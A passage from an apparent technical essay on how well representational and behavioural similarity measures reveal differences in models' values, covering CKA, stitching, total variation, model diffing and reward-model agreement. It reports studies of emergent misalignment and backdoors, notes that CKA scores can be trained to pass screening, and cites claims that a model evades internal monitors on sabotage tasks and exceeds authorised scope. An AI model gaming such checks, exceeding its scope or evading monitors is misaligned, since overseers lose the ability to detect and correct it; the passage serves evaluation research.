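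Subtracting column means also hides a constant shift in a feature. Suppose a network refuses a request when its "harmful" feature is above 0, the feature follows a bell curve centered on 0, and fine-tuning lowers it by 3 standard deviations on every input. The networks before and after fine-tuning still match perfectly on all three measures, but the share of requests refused falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

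### How well the scores track behaviour

Ding and colleagues tested whether such scores track differences in what networks can do. In the deletion experiment on BERT from the first section, orthogonal Procrustes detected the damage once about 85% of the components were gone and the sentiment classifier's accuracy had fallen to 70%. CKA detected it later.

They also built collections of networks that differed in some respect, such as the random start. In each collection, they took the most accurate network or layer as a reference and checked whether those farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for some of the language tests, where 1 means that the rankings by distance and by accuracy difference are identical.

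| What varied | Accuracy at | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed of fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
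| Random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first two rows concern whether a layer contains certain information, and all the measures do well on them. The other rows concern what the whole model does on unfamiliar inputs, which is closer to a safety question. The correlations in those rows range from moderate to almost zero.

The third row is still encouraging. The fine-tuned models performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary pairs alone, so the activations on those pairs contained some evidence of a difference that would only appear on the misleading ones. Comparing the models' answers to the ordinary pairs might have missed it. These are small models from before 2021, and the correlations may not hold for current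 ones.

CKA also produces false alarms. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving part of the data far enough in one direction drives CKA down to a limit that is usually low, even if the move has no effect on the network. They moved some of an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA quickly fell to about 0, although the same simple classifier was more than 90% accurate on both versions.

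Moving a single picture very far had a similar effect. Suppose we add a third neuron to the two-feature example. The next layer ignores this neuron, and its value is 0 on 9,999 prompts and 3,000 on the other. CKA drops from 1 to 0.11 because that one prompt creates more variance than the topic does. Such outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the later layers of large networks had seemed so similar to one another because of a few dominant inputs.

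The most worrying result for safety is that training can manipulate CKA scores. Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they made all the layers score as similar, and 85.4% after they made them score as different. They also produced score charts shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. A supplier who knew that a customer would screen models by CKA could presumably train a model to pass in the same way.

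Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, used a more direct test called *stitching*. They took one network's activations at some layer, passed them through a linear converter, and fed the result into the remaining layers of another network. If the combined network works, the second network can use the first one's representation. Image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization could usually be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, and the worst case kept 80% of the second network's accuracy.

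They then stitched a network to itself and trained the converter to lower CKA without hurting performance. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Stitching separately trained networks of the same general type gave an average CKA of 0.92. By this measure, a network was less similar to a working version of itself than to a separately trained one.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that accuracy after stitching is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.7, which has no intuitive meaning. But stitching can hide differences in values too. If one model detects harmful requests but carries them out, a converter could pass its "harmful" feature to a model that refuses such requests, and the combined model would refuse. The test would show that the first model has the information the second one needs, but not how the first model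 uses it.

### Models with nearly identical outputs

Comparing two models' behaviour might show whether their activations are alike, even if comparing their activations can't show how they behave. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies this for the last layer of a class of models that includes most language models. Such a model turns a prompt x into a list of activations f(x), has a fixed vector g(y) for each possible next word y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).

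If two models have exactly the same outputs, and their activations and word vectors span all the dimensions of the last layer, then by an existing theorem their last-layer activations must be related by an invertible linear map. The spanning condition is easy to meet, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 word vectors and at most a few thousand dimensions. By this standard, a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps, as CCA does. CKA is too strict, since the amplified feature in the example above leaves the outputs identical but gives a CKA of 0.71.

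The guarantee does not hold when outputs are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a KL divergence as close to 0 as we like even though no linear map relates their activations. A small version of their construction uses two dimensions and four answers. The answer vectors have length 10 and point north, east, south and west. The activation for each prompt has length 1 and points in the same direction as the best answer's vector. The first model has the answers in the order A, B, C, D around the compass, and the second has them in the order A, C, B, D.

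When A is the best answer, both models give it a probability of 99.99%, but the first model ranks B and D joint second and C last, while the second ranks C and D joint second and B last. The KL divergence between their outputs is only 0.0005, and the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any set of answers, is 0.00005. Yet for an equal mix of the four kinds of prompt, CKA and the average CCA correlation are both 0.5. If the answer vectors had length 5, the KL divergence would be 0.033. Lengthening them therefore makes the outputs more similar without changing the activations.

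This case is like that of the agent in the first section, which went to A like its user but disagreed about B and C. Both models choose A, but they would differ if something ruled A out. The low CKA is a useful warning here, because the KL divergence gives almost no weight to answers that neither model is likely to choose. The difference also shows up in the outputs if we compare log-probabilities instead of probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that a small distance guarantees similar last-layer activations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) applies the same idea to logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

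Something similar happens in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had clearly different last-layer representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the differences may shrink as models grow. None of these results covers the earlier layers, which may differ even more.

### Whether a measure should ignore rotation

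A measure that ignores rotation treats every direction in activation space as equally meaningful. This fits the view, common until recently, that single neurons mean very little. For example, a well-known neuron in one image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If the assignment is arbitrary, we lose nothing by ignoring which neurons represent which concepts.

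Several works from autumn 2026 challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on what counts as one job. His working hypothesis is that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another, as when a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

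Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it does the same job for both, which is to promote the word "John".

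Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert modules of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a comparison could concentrate on a small share of strong activations, though a small share can still be a large number. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply doesn't test whether neurons have one main job, so it bears much more on whether a neuron-by-neuron comparison would be practical than on whether it would be meaningful.

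Suppose one neuron represents harmful requests and another represents ships. Rotating the two by 45 degrees gives two neurons that each respond to a mixture. The standard argument against counting this as a real change is that the next layer can compensate for it. If that layer's weights rotate in the same way, every later computation stays the same, and the two networks behave identically. This argument is correct even if individual neurons are meaningful, because a concept that is easy to read in one network is still present in the rotated one.

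But the reply only applies when the next layer changes to match the rotation. A rotation alone usually damages the network. As a baseline, Csiszárik and colleagues joined separately trained networks without any converter. On a task with ten classes, the average cross-entropy between the combined network and the second network was 6.99 for one design and 4.69 for another. Giving every class the same probability would score 2.30. They also note that rotating a good converter's output leaves CKA unchanged but usually ruins the combined network.

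There is also a reason to expect that training won't produce arbitrary rotations of neurons. A network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Some common functions never give a negative output, for instance, whereas rotating two such neurons by 45 degrees makes one of them negative on some inputs. So for these layers a measure arguably needs to ignore only the order of the neurons, and ignoring all rotations adds missed differences for no benefit. In the two-feature example, permutation Procrustes gives the flipped sign a squared distance of 0.04 instead of 0. (The argument is weaker for the running total to which each transformer layer adds its output, because the nonlinear functions don't act on its entries one at a time.)

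However, matching neurons one to one may be too strict. When Csiszárik and colleagues forced 80 to 90% of a converter's entries to zero, so that each neuron could draw on only a few others, converters fitted to the activations alone stopped working. Converters trained on the task worked better, but the networks evidently didn't contain the same neurons in a different order. Cammarata's account suggests one reason, at least for networks of different sizes. A small network may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for several kinds of car. Neither a permutation nor a rotation can line these up.

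### Before and after fine-tuning

The problem is much easier when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. The fine-tuned model starts from the other's weights, so neuron 500 in one normally corresponds to neuron 500 in the other, and a comparison has little reason to ignore even a reordering of the neurons.

This matters for *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three such models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. On 168 prompts from outside those fields, with eight answers to each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. CKA between such a model and its parent might not reveal the change, because the model still has to represent topics, grammar and facts, which probably account for most of the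 variance. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a similar result for networks that learned several tasks in sequence. CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks fell drastically.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a more specific measure. It measures how far the activations of different versions of a model lie along the direction in which training to follow instructions moved them. From about layer 30, the misaligned version moves away from the instruction-trained model and closer to the base model, which never had that training. The pattern is similar for harmless and toxic text.

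If fine-tuning moves the activations by about the same amount on every input, CKA will miss most of the change, because it subtracts the column means before calculating similarity. A developer could avoid this by comparing the means as well. The weakness of the specific measure is that it depends on somebody choosing the right direction in advance.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its parent. They apply this to models with backdoors and emergent misalignment, among others, and report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their method shows which neuron changed and what it adds to the output, information that CKA discards. The method seems a better starting point for checking what fine-tuning did to a model than any single score that ignores rotation.

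### What the scores can say about values

A model that refuses harmful requests and a model that seeks them out both need to recognise them. The two could have identical activations up to some layer and differ only in what later layers do with those activations. A high CKA at that layer would correctly show that both models distinguish the same requests in much the same way. But it would be no evidence that they share a value, because the value lies in the step from recognising a request to acting on it.

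The refinement test from the first section leads to the same conclusion. The network with the flipped sign and an unchanged next layer reverses every refusal, while the network whose next layer compensates for the flip behaves exactly like the original. Both have a CKA of 1 with the original, so CKA fails the test for any use that depends on which requests the model refuses. CCA and orthogonal Procrustes fail it too.

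A low score is also ambiguous, since it may come from one outlier or from a change that the next layer cancels. It is still a reason to investigate, particularly if CKA between a model and its parent drops after a round of training that should have changed little. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and asking which kind of similarity each one captures.

If we know the weights that the next layer applies to a network's activations, we can compare what that layer receives. Let w be the weights that turn the first network's activations X into a decision to refuse, and v the corresponding weights for the second network's activations Y. In the two-feature example, the correlation between Xw and Yv is −1 if the feature's sign flips and the next layer stays the same, and +1 if the next layer compensates. Amplifying the feature while the next layer divides by ten also gives +1.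 Deleting the feature makes Yv the same for every request. The correlation is then undefined, but the constant Yv shows that the second network no longer distinguishes between requests.

Finding w in a real model is much harder than computing CKA. Many layers may use the same feature for different purposes, and even if a simple classifier can extract "harmful" from a layer, the model may not use it. Researchers have to change the activations, for example by switching off neurons or adding a pattern, and see whether the decision changes.

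## Distances between observed behaviours

A developer who wants to know whether two models refuse the same requests can also compare what the models do. A *behavioural distance* uses only the outputs or actions of two systems on a set of inputs. It needs no access to weights or activations, so an outside researcher can compute one for two commercial chatbots. It also directly compares the answers and actions, which are the only way a model can help or harm people. If two models act alike in every situation they will ever meet, it makes little practical difference which one we use, however different their activations are. But nobody can observe more than a small sample of those situations.

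### From prompts to a distance

Most behavioural distances take four steps:

1. Choose the inputs, such as 1,000 user requests.
2. Sample outputs. A language model normally picks its words at random from a distribution, so one answer per prompt may not be typical.
3. Map each output to the features that should count, such as its exact wording, its meaning, or a code like "refused".
4. Compare the distributions of those features.

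In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) set out a procedure of this kind for organisations that have to manage the risks of the models they use. They run the same prompt many times, each in a fresh session, and group answers that mean the same thing. They are right to treat this grouping as a part of the measurement that needs its own validation, because it largely determines which differences the distance ignores.

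Suppose three versions of a chatbot get the question of whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the correct answer is no.

| Answer | Original | Reworded | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, ask a pharmacist first." | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| "Please check with a pharmacist before you do." | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| "Yes, that's fine." | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions P and Q is

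TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no output in common. If we compare exact wording, Original is 0.9 from Reworded and only 0.3 from Riskier. If we first code each answer as "warns" or "approves", Original is 0 from Reworded and still 0.3 from Riskier. So exact wording raises a false alarm over a harmless change of phrase, and makes it look three times as large as a fourfold increase in dangerous answers.

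Coding can never increase the total variation distance, but it can hide any difference within a category. If Riskier also began to recommend a dangerous dose in half of its warnings, the coded distance would stay at 0.3.

### What a small distance guarantees

Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outputs. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that a small value limits how much the result of any test can change. The answers that pass a test form a set, so the two systems' pass rates on a prompt can't differ by more than the total variation on that prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the same limit for a whole test set. If the average total variation is 0.02, the pass rates can't differ by more than 2 percentage points, however single answers to those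 prompts are marked.

That guarantee is stronger than any from a single benchmark score, but it covers only prompts from the same distribution. It also weakens when a test uses many answers together. If the total variation is 0.01 per answer, it can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, between sets of 100 independent answers.

The KL divergence, which training uses to keep a policy close to its reference, can also serve as a distance between systems:

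KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

KL divergence isn't symmetric. With the coded answers, it is 0.23 from Original to Riskier and 0.31 from Riskier to Original. It is infinite if P ever produces an output that Q never does, which happens with the exact wording of Original and Reworded. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, because TV ≤ √(KL/2), but the reverse isn't true.

Price and colleagues explain that developers mostly use KL anyway because, for text, the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each word, which is easy to compute when the models' probabilities are available. Total variation does not add up this way. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their midpoint and so is always finite.

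### The noise floor

If two copies of a chatbot each refuse a borderline request half the time, their distributions are identical, but single answers from each will disagree half the time. Taking more samples solves this when each answer is coded only as a refusal or not, but not when exact wording is compared, because two long answers are almost never the same. Two sets of a few hundred stories sampled from the same model would appear to have a total variation distance near 1.

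Price and colleagues avoid this problem by using the models' probabilities. Total variation equals the average of |P(y) − Q(y)| / (P(y) + Q(y)) over answers drawn equally from both systems, so a few hundred answers are enough to estimate it if both systems' probabilities for each answer are available. The researchers used this method to compare vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models, with identical weights for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Each program generated 512 stories about a robot learning to paint, all 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

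The total variation between the two programs was 0.586, although they were running the same model. Each program kept only its 20 most likely tokens at every step, and about half of the total variation came from stories containing a token that one program had excluded. A KL estimate would be infinite on these stories. The total variation also depended on batch size. Rescoring the same stories gave 0.363 in batches of 256 and 0.423 in batches of 1,024.

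Tiny numerical differences between the two programs add up over 500 tokens, and a measure based on exact wording picks up all of them, though nobody would conclude that the programs give the model different values. A developer who gets a total variation of 0.6 between two different models should therefore measure the distance between two installations of one model before drawing conclusions about the models' values.

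Some of the noise comes from measurement, because the same program may report slightly different probabilities each time, which inflates the estimated distance. Price and colleagues call the estimated distance between a system and an independent copy of itself the *self-noise floor*. As they averaged more repeated queries, the distance between two settings that ran the same code kept falling along with this floor, while the distance between two settings that differed levelled off above zero.

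In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tested whether an AI agent takes the same steps when it gets a task in another language. They ran eight models on parallel tasks in 41 languages, about 2.4 million runs in all, and compared the sequences of tool calls, or *traces*. The models could call five tools, such as Search and Translate. The similarity of two traces is twice the number of matching steps divided by their combined length. For example, "Translate, Search, Finish" and "Search, Finish" share two steps, so they score 4/5 = 0.8.

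At a moderate level of randomness, four models in the study had an average similarity of 0.60 between languages. Two runs of the same task in the same language scored only 0.70 on average, and between 0.63 and 0.80 for individual models, so most of the shortfall from 1 occurs even when the language stays the same. Traces from unrelated tasks scored about 0.56, only slightly below the score between languages, because there are so few tools to choose from.

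| | Same task, same language | Same task, different languages | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate randomness | 0.703 | 0.601 | 0.102 | 0.85 |
| Most likely token every time | 0.837 | 0.606 | 0.231 | 0.72 |

Removing the randomness made the models more consistent with themselves but hardly more consistent across languages. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the effect of language, and had masked more than half of it.

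Subtracting the noise floor is necessary, but it doesn't make different systems comparable, because a model that rarely repeats itself has little room to show any further difference. Qwen3-235B had the largest gap of the four models with moderate randomness. Without randomness, it had the smallest gap and was also the least consistent with itself. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio, which was between 71% and 73% for all four models without randomness. But the ratio treats a similarity of 0 as no agreement, even though unrelated traces score 0.56. Correcting for chance lowers the ratio to roughly a fifth of its value, so it doesn't literally mean that the models keep 72% of their behaviour.

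Turning outputs into features can also create false similarity. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced no readable trace in 76% of its runs, mostly because it named its tools in ordinary sentences instead of the required format. Two empty traces count as a perfect match, so this model had the two highest raw similarity scores in the study. Mukherjee and colleagues drop such pairs and report the share of unreadable runs separately, which seems the only safe approach.

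### Similar meaning and similar decisions

A measure can ignore wording by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate encoder model computes to represent what a text means. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, collected answers from 32 models to the same 10,000 prompts. They converted each answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, measured the straight-line distance between two models' answers to each prompt, and averaged over prompts. They prove that the result is a pseudometric. It is 0 whenever the encoder gives the same numbers for both models' answers to every prompt, even if the models differ.

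For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, such as Claude or Llama. Newer models were closer to other families' models than older models were. Both findings held when Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other encoders, whose distances had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original distances.

This trend is weak evidence that models' values are converging, because the prompts came from public benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. As models improve, more of them will answer such questions correctly, and correct answers resemble each other whatever the models' values are. Qiao and colleagues make no causal claim about the trend. They collected only one answer per prompt, so their distances include the noise described above.

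They also tried the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares the pattern of distances among one model's answers with the pattern among another's. It ignores which answer belongs to which prompt. Suppose one model says yes to two harmless requests and no to two harmful ones, while another does the opposite. Each has two identical yeses and two identical noes, so the discrepancy is 0. The measure may be useful for studying how varied models' answers are, but it can't show whether two models make the same decisions.

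Even when we compare answers to the same prompt, similar meaning doesn't guarantee similar decisions. In Hasan (2026), *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, small "student" models learned to imitate the answers of larger "teacher" models. The table shows results for a student and teacher from the Qwen family on 1,000 new prompts. Refusal agreement is the share of prompts on which both models, or neither, gave a refusal or a similarly guarded answer.

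| Teacher answers used in training | Embedding similarity | Refusal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.834 | 0.861 |
| 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.878 |
| 2,000 | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| 4,000 | 0.862 | 0.876 |

With more training data, the student's answers became steadily more like the teacher's, but its decisions about when to refuse didn't clearly become more similar. A share near 87% of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. An embedding similarity of 0.86 would therefore have been poor evidence that the student had learned the teacher's refusal policy.

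Agreement of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the models refuse. Two models that each independently refuse a random 7% of prompts would agree on 87% of all prompts. The code also ignores how a model answers when it doesn't refuse. Hasan observed that the students usually stayed cautious on sensitive topics but varied in how much they qualified their advice.

Hasan also trained classifiers to tell teacher and student apart. Their accuracy gives a lower bound on total variation (TV). A classifier that sees one answer and has to say which of two equally likely systems wrote it can be right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so an accuracy of a implies a TV of at least 2a − 1. A classifier based on the language model DistilBERT was right 77.8% of the time for the Qwen student before it learned from the teacher and 59.8% afterwards, so the average TV was at least about 0.56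 before and 0.20 after.

These are only lower limits, because a better classifier might find more. For the Llama student after training, a classifier based on RoBERTa was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while one based on DistilBERT was right 54.5% of the time. A developer who had used only RoBERTa might have concluded that student and teacher were indistinguishable. A successful classifier also doesn't show that a difference matters, since it may be relying on formatting.

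Even the final answer may be too coarse a feature for comparing agents. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models often began non-English tasks by calling the translation tool. If the translation contains an error, the agent fails in a way that no English test would reveal. Permissions and audits also apply to an agent's individual steps, so a comparison meant to support them has to include those steps.

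### Differences on rare inputs

Suppose two systems behave identically except on 1 prompt in 10,000, where one of them does something disastrous. Total variation can't exceed 1 on any prompt, so its average over prompts is at most 0.0001. By the earlier guarantee, no way of marking single answers to prompts from this distribution could make the two systems' pass rates differ by more than 0.01 percentage points. But if the disastrous system handled a million such prompts a day, it would do something disastrous about 100 times a day.

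Sampling probably won't find the difference either. The chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. It takes about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including even one such case, and somebody then has to notice it among the others. The true KL divergence could be infinite here, because one system does something the other never does, but an estimate from samples can't show this until one of them includes the event.

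A tiny distance between two systems' behaviours can matter when one outcome is very costly. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest giving each outcome a cost and comparing the systems' average losses. If the disastrous action costs $10 million and everything else costs nothing, a total variation distance of 0.0001 can add $1,000 to the average cost of a request. This method corrects the weight of a rare outcome only if the outcome is in the data, and they acknowledge that rare events may never appear in a finite sample.

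The average also depends on who sends the prompts. If a new group of users sends the critical kind of prompt one time in ten, the total variation for that group may be as high as 0.1. Hidden triggers are the extreme case, because random prompts may never contain the trigger, while someone who knows it can include it in every prompt.

### When a model recognises a test

More samples help only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A comparison on ordinary prompts could easily have missed this difference, because few ordinary tasks give a model reason to exceed its scope.

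The test distinguishes the two models' behaviour under test conditions, but it is less clear how well it distinguishes their behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside findings about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the system card, disputes that some of the model's better-aligned behaviour is good news rather than a warning sign.

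According to the same commentary, GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It can avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Developers may therefore be unable to rely on that reasoning to tell whether the model recognised a test.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently outside it, but if it does, this is a worse problem than rare inputs. A set of 30,000 prompts will probably include a rare input that reveals a difference. But if a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises every prompt in a set as a test, then even a million prompts of the same kind will show only good behaviour. Developers can make tests more realistic or compare systems on records of real use, but realistic tests may still contain clues that the designers overlooked, and records of real use only exist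 once a system is in use.

### Different aims behind the same behaviour

Systems can also behave identically for different reasons, like the agent that went to A with its user but disagreed about B and C. One model may follow a rule because it values the rule's purpose, while another follows it only to avoid a penalty. Their outputs may be the same as long as the penalty is in place.

A defender of behavioural measures can reply that the difference in aims matters only if it leads to different behaviour somewhere. If the penalty will always be there, the two models are equivalent for anyone who cares about outcomes. This seems right, but it requires the developer to know every circumstance in which the models will operate, including those in which the penalty fails.

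Changing the circumstances can help separate competing explanations. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can work out the rules behind an agent's behaviour. Each model watched a hidden program play a game such as poker and tried to write a program that would make the same moves. The test used 75 hidden programs and five games. Starting from a simple program, the weakest of the twelve models eliminated 34% of the initial difference from the hidden program's moves, and the best eliminated 72%.

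The models could also design opponents to draw out informative behaviour from the hidden program. Across four models, this improved results in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but most of the benefit went to the stronger models. The average distance between DeepSeek v4 Pro's copies and the hidden programs fell from 0.26 to 0.20, whereas GPT-5.4-mini's stayed at 0.23. So running experiments helps only an investigator who can design good ones. Even a perfect score would show only that the copy made the same moves as the hidden program in the games used for scoring, since different rules can produce the same moves.

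### Searching for differences

A developer who suspects a difference can choose prompts that make it more common. If a difference affects 1 ordinary prompt in 10,000 but 1 in 100 prompts about computer security, then 1,000 security prompts will almost certainly include it. The distance on those prompts doesn't describe ordinary use, but that is fine when the aim is to find a problem. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest several ways to vary a prompt, such as rephrasing it, adding demographic details about the user or describing an emergency. All of these depend on somebody guessing where the difference might be.

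Automated *model diffing* looks for differences that nobody has guessed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one method, another language model describes the differences between each pair of answers. The system then groups these descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "this model gives more harmful advice". A second method runs the answers through a separate reader model and looks for features in its activations that occur more often with one model's answers. A judge model then checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

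Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, an example of emergent misalignment, promoted harmful actions. The judge found this difference in only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but in all 17 the fine-tuned model gave the harmful advice. An average distance could easily have hidden this difference among other changes, such as the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

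Kempf and colleagues also used the methods to compare two versions of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found an undocumented change in formatting. They confirmed it by counting the answers with tables, whose share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. They also used the KL divergence to locate the tokens on which two models disagreed most. The disagreements it located were real but mostly about formatting, as one would expect from a measure that compares wording.

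A search of this size is unlikely to find very rare differences. A behaviour that affects 3.4% of prompts would appear about 34 times in 1,000, while one that affects 1 in 10,000 would probably not appear at all. Some differences may also leave almost no trace in the answers. Kempf and colleagues examined a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to reveal it, and no answer stated it. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

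## Agreement scores between reward models

Unlike a chatbot, a reward model outputs only one number for each prompt and answer. Two models' numbers are seldom on the same scale, so researchers usually compare how the models rank answers instead. But two rankings can match almost everywhere and still lead to very different results, because selection and training depend mostly on the top-ranked answers.

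### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from labels that record which of two answers a judge chose. The usual way to turn scores into choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))],

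where x is the prompt and r the score. This is the formula for a judge who errs more often on close calls, with β = 1. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, this loss is 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the data don't determine the general level of scores for that prompt. One model may score every answer to a question 5 points higher than another model does, even though both predict the same choices.

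Ranking accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Pairwise agreement replaces the labels with a second reward model's ranking. It is the share of answer pairs {y, y′} for which

sign(r₁(x, y) − r₁(x, y′)) = sign(r₂(x, y) − r₂(x, y′)).

Some benchmarks use larger groups of answers. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model scores one correct and three incorrect answers, and succeeds only if the correct one gets the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

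### What a ranking leaves out

How the developer uses the reward model determines whether these scores leave out anything important. A common use is *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

| What agreement ignores | Harmless when | Harmful when |
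|---|---|---|
| A constant added to all scores for one prompt | The use compares only answers to the same prompt | A fixed threshold decides which answers to block |
| Any order-preserving change of the scores for one prompt | Somebody simply picks the top answer | Training turns the scores into probabilities |
| The size of each gap | One reward model decides alone, by rank | A developer averages several models' scores |
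| Where in the ranking an error falls | The choice is between two random answers and all errors cost the same | The use concentrates on top-scoring answers |

The first three are exact invariances. They are harmless for best-of-N selection because, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?*, the result depends only on the scores' ranks. Ties aside, two reward models with 100% agreement on all possible answers are therefore interchangeable for this use.

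The last row differs from the others because an error anywhere in the ranking lowers the agreement score. But every wrongly ordered pair counts the same, so an agreement of 98% guarantees much less than its closeness to 100% suggests.

### The worst answer on top

Suppose a language model is equally likely to give any of 100 answers to a prompt, with qualities from 1 to 100. One reward model ranks them correctly. A second gives the same ranking, except that it puts the worst answer at the top. Only the 99 pairs that include this answer change order, out of 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950, so the two models agree on 98% of pairs. But if we use the second model to pick the top answer out of all 100, we get the worst one, whereas the first model would give us the best.

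Best-of-N selection with the second model returns the worst answer whenever that answer is among the N samples. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 2% for N = 2, 15% for N = 16 and 47% for N = 64. The 98% agreement score therefore fairly describes the risk for a choice between two random answers, but it becomes more misleading as the developer generates more answers.

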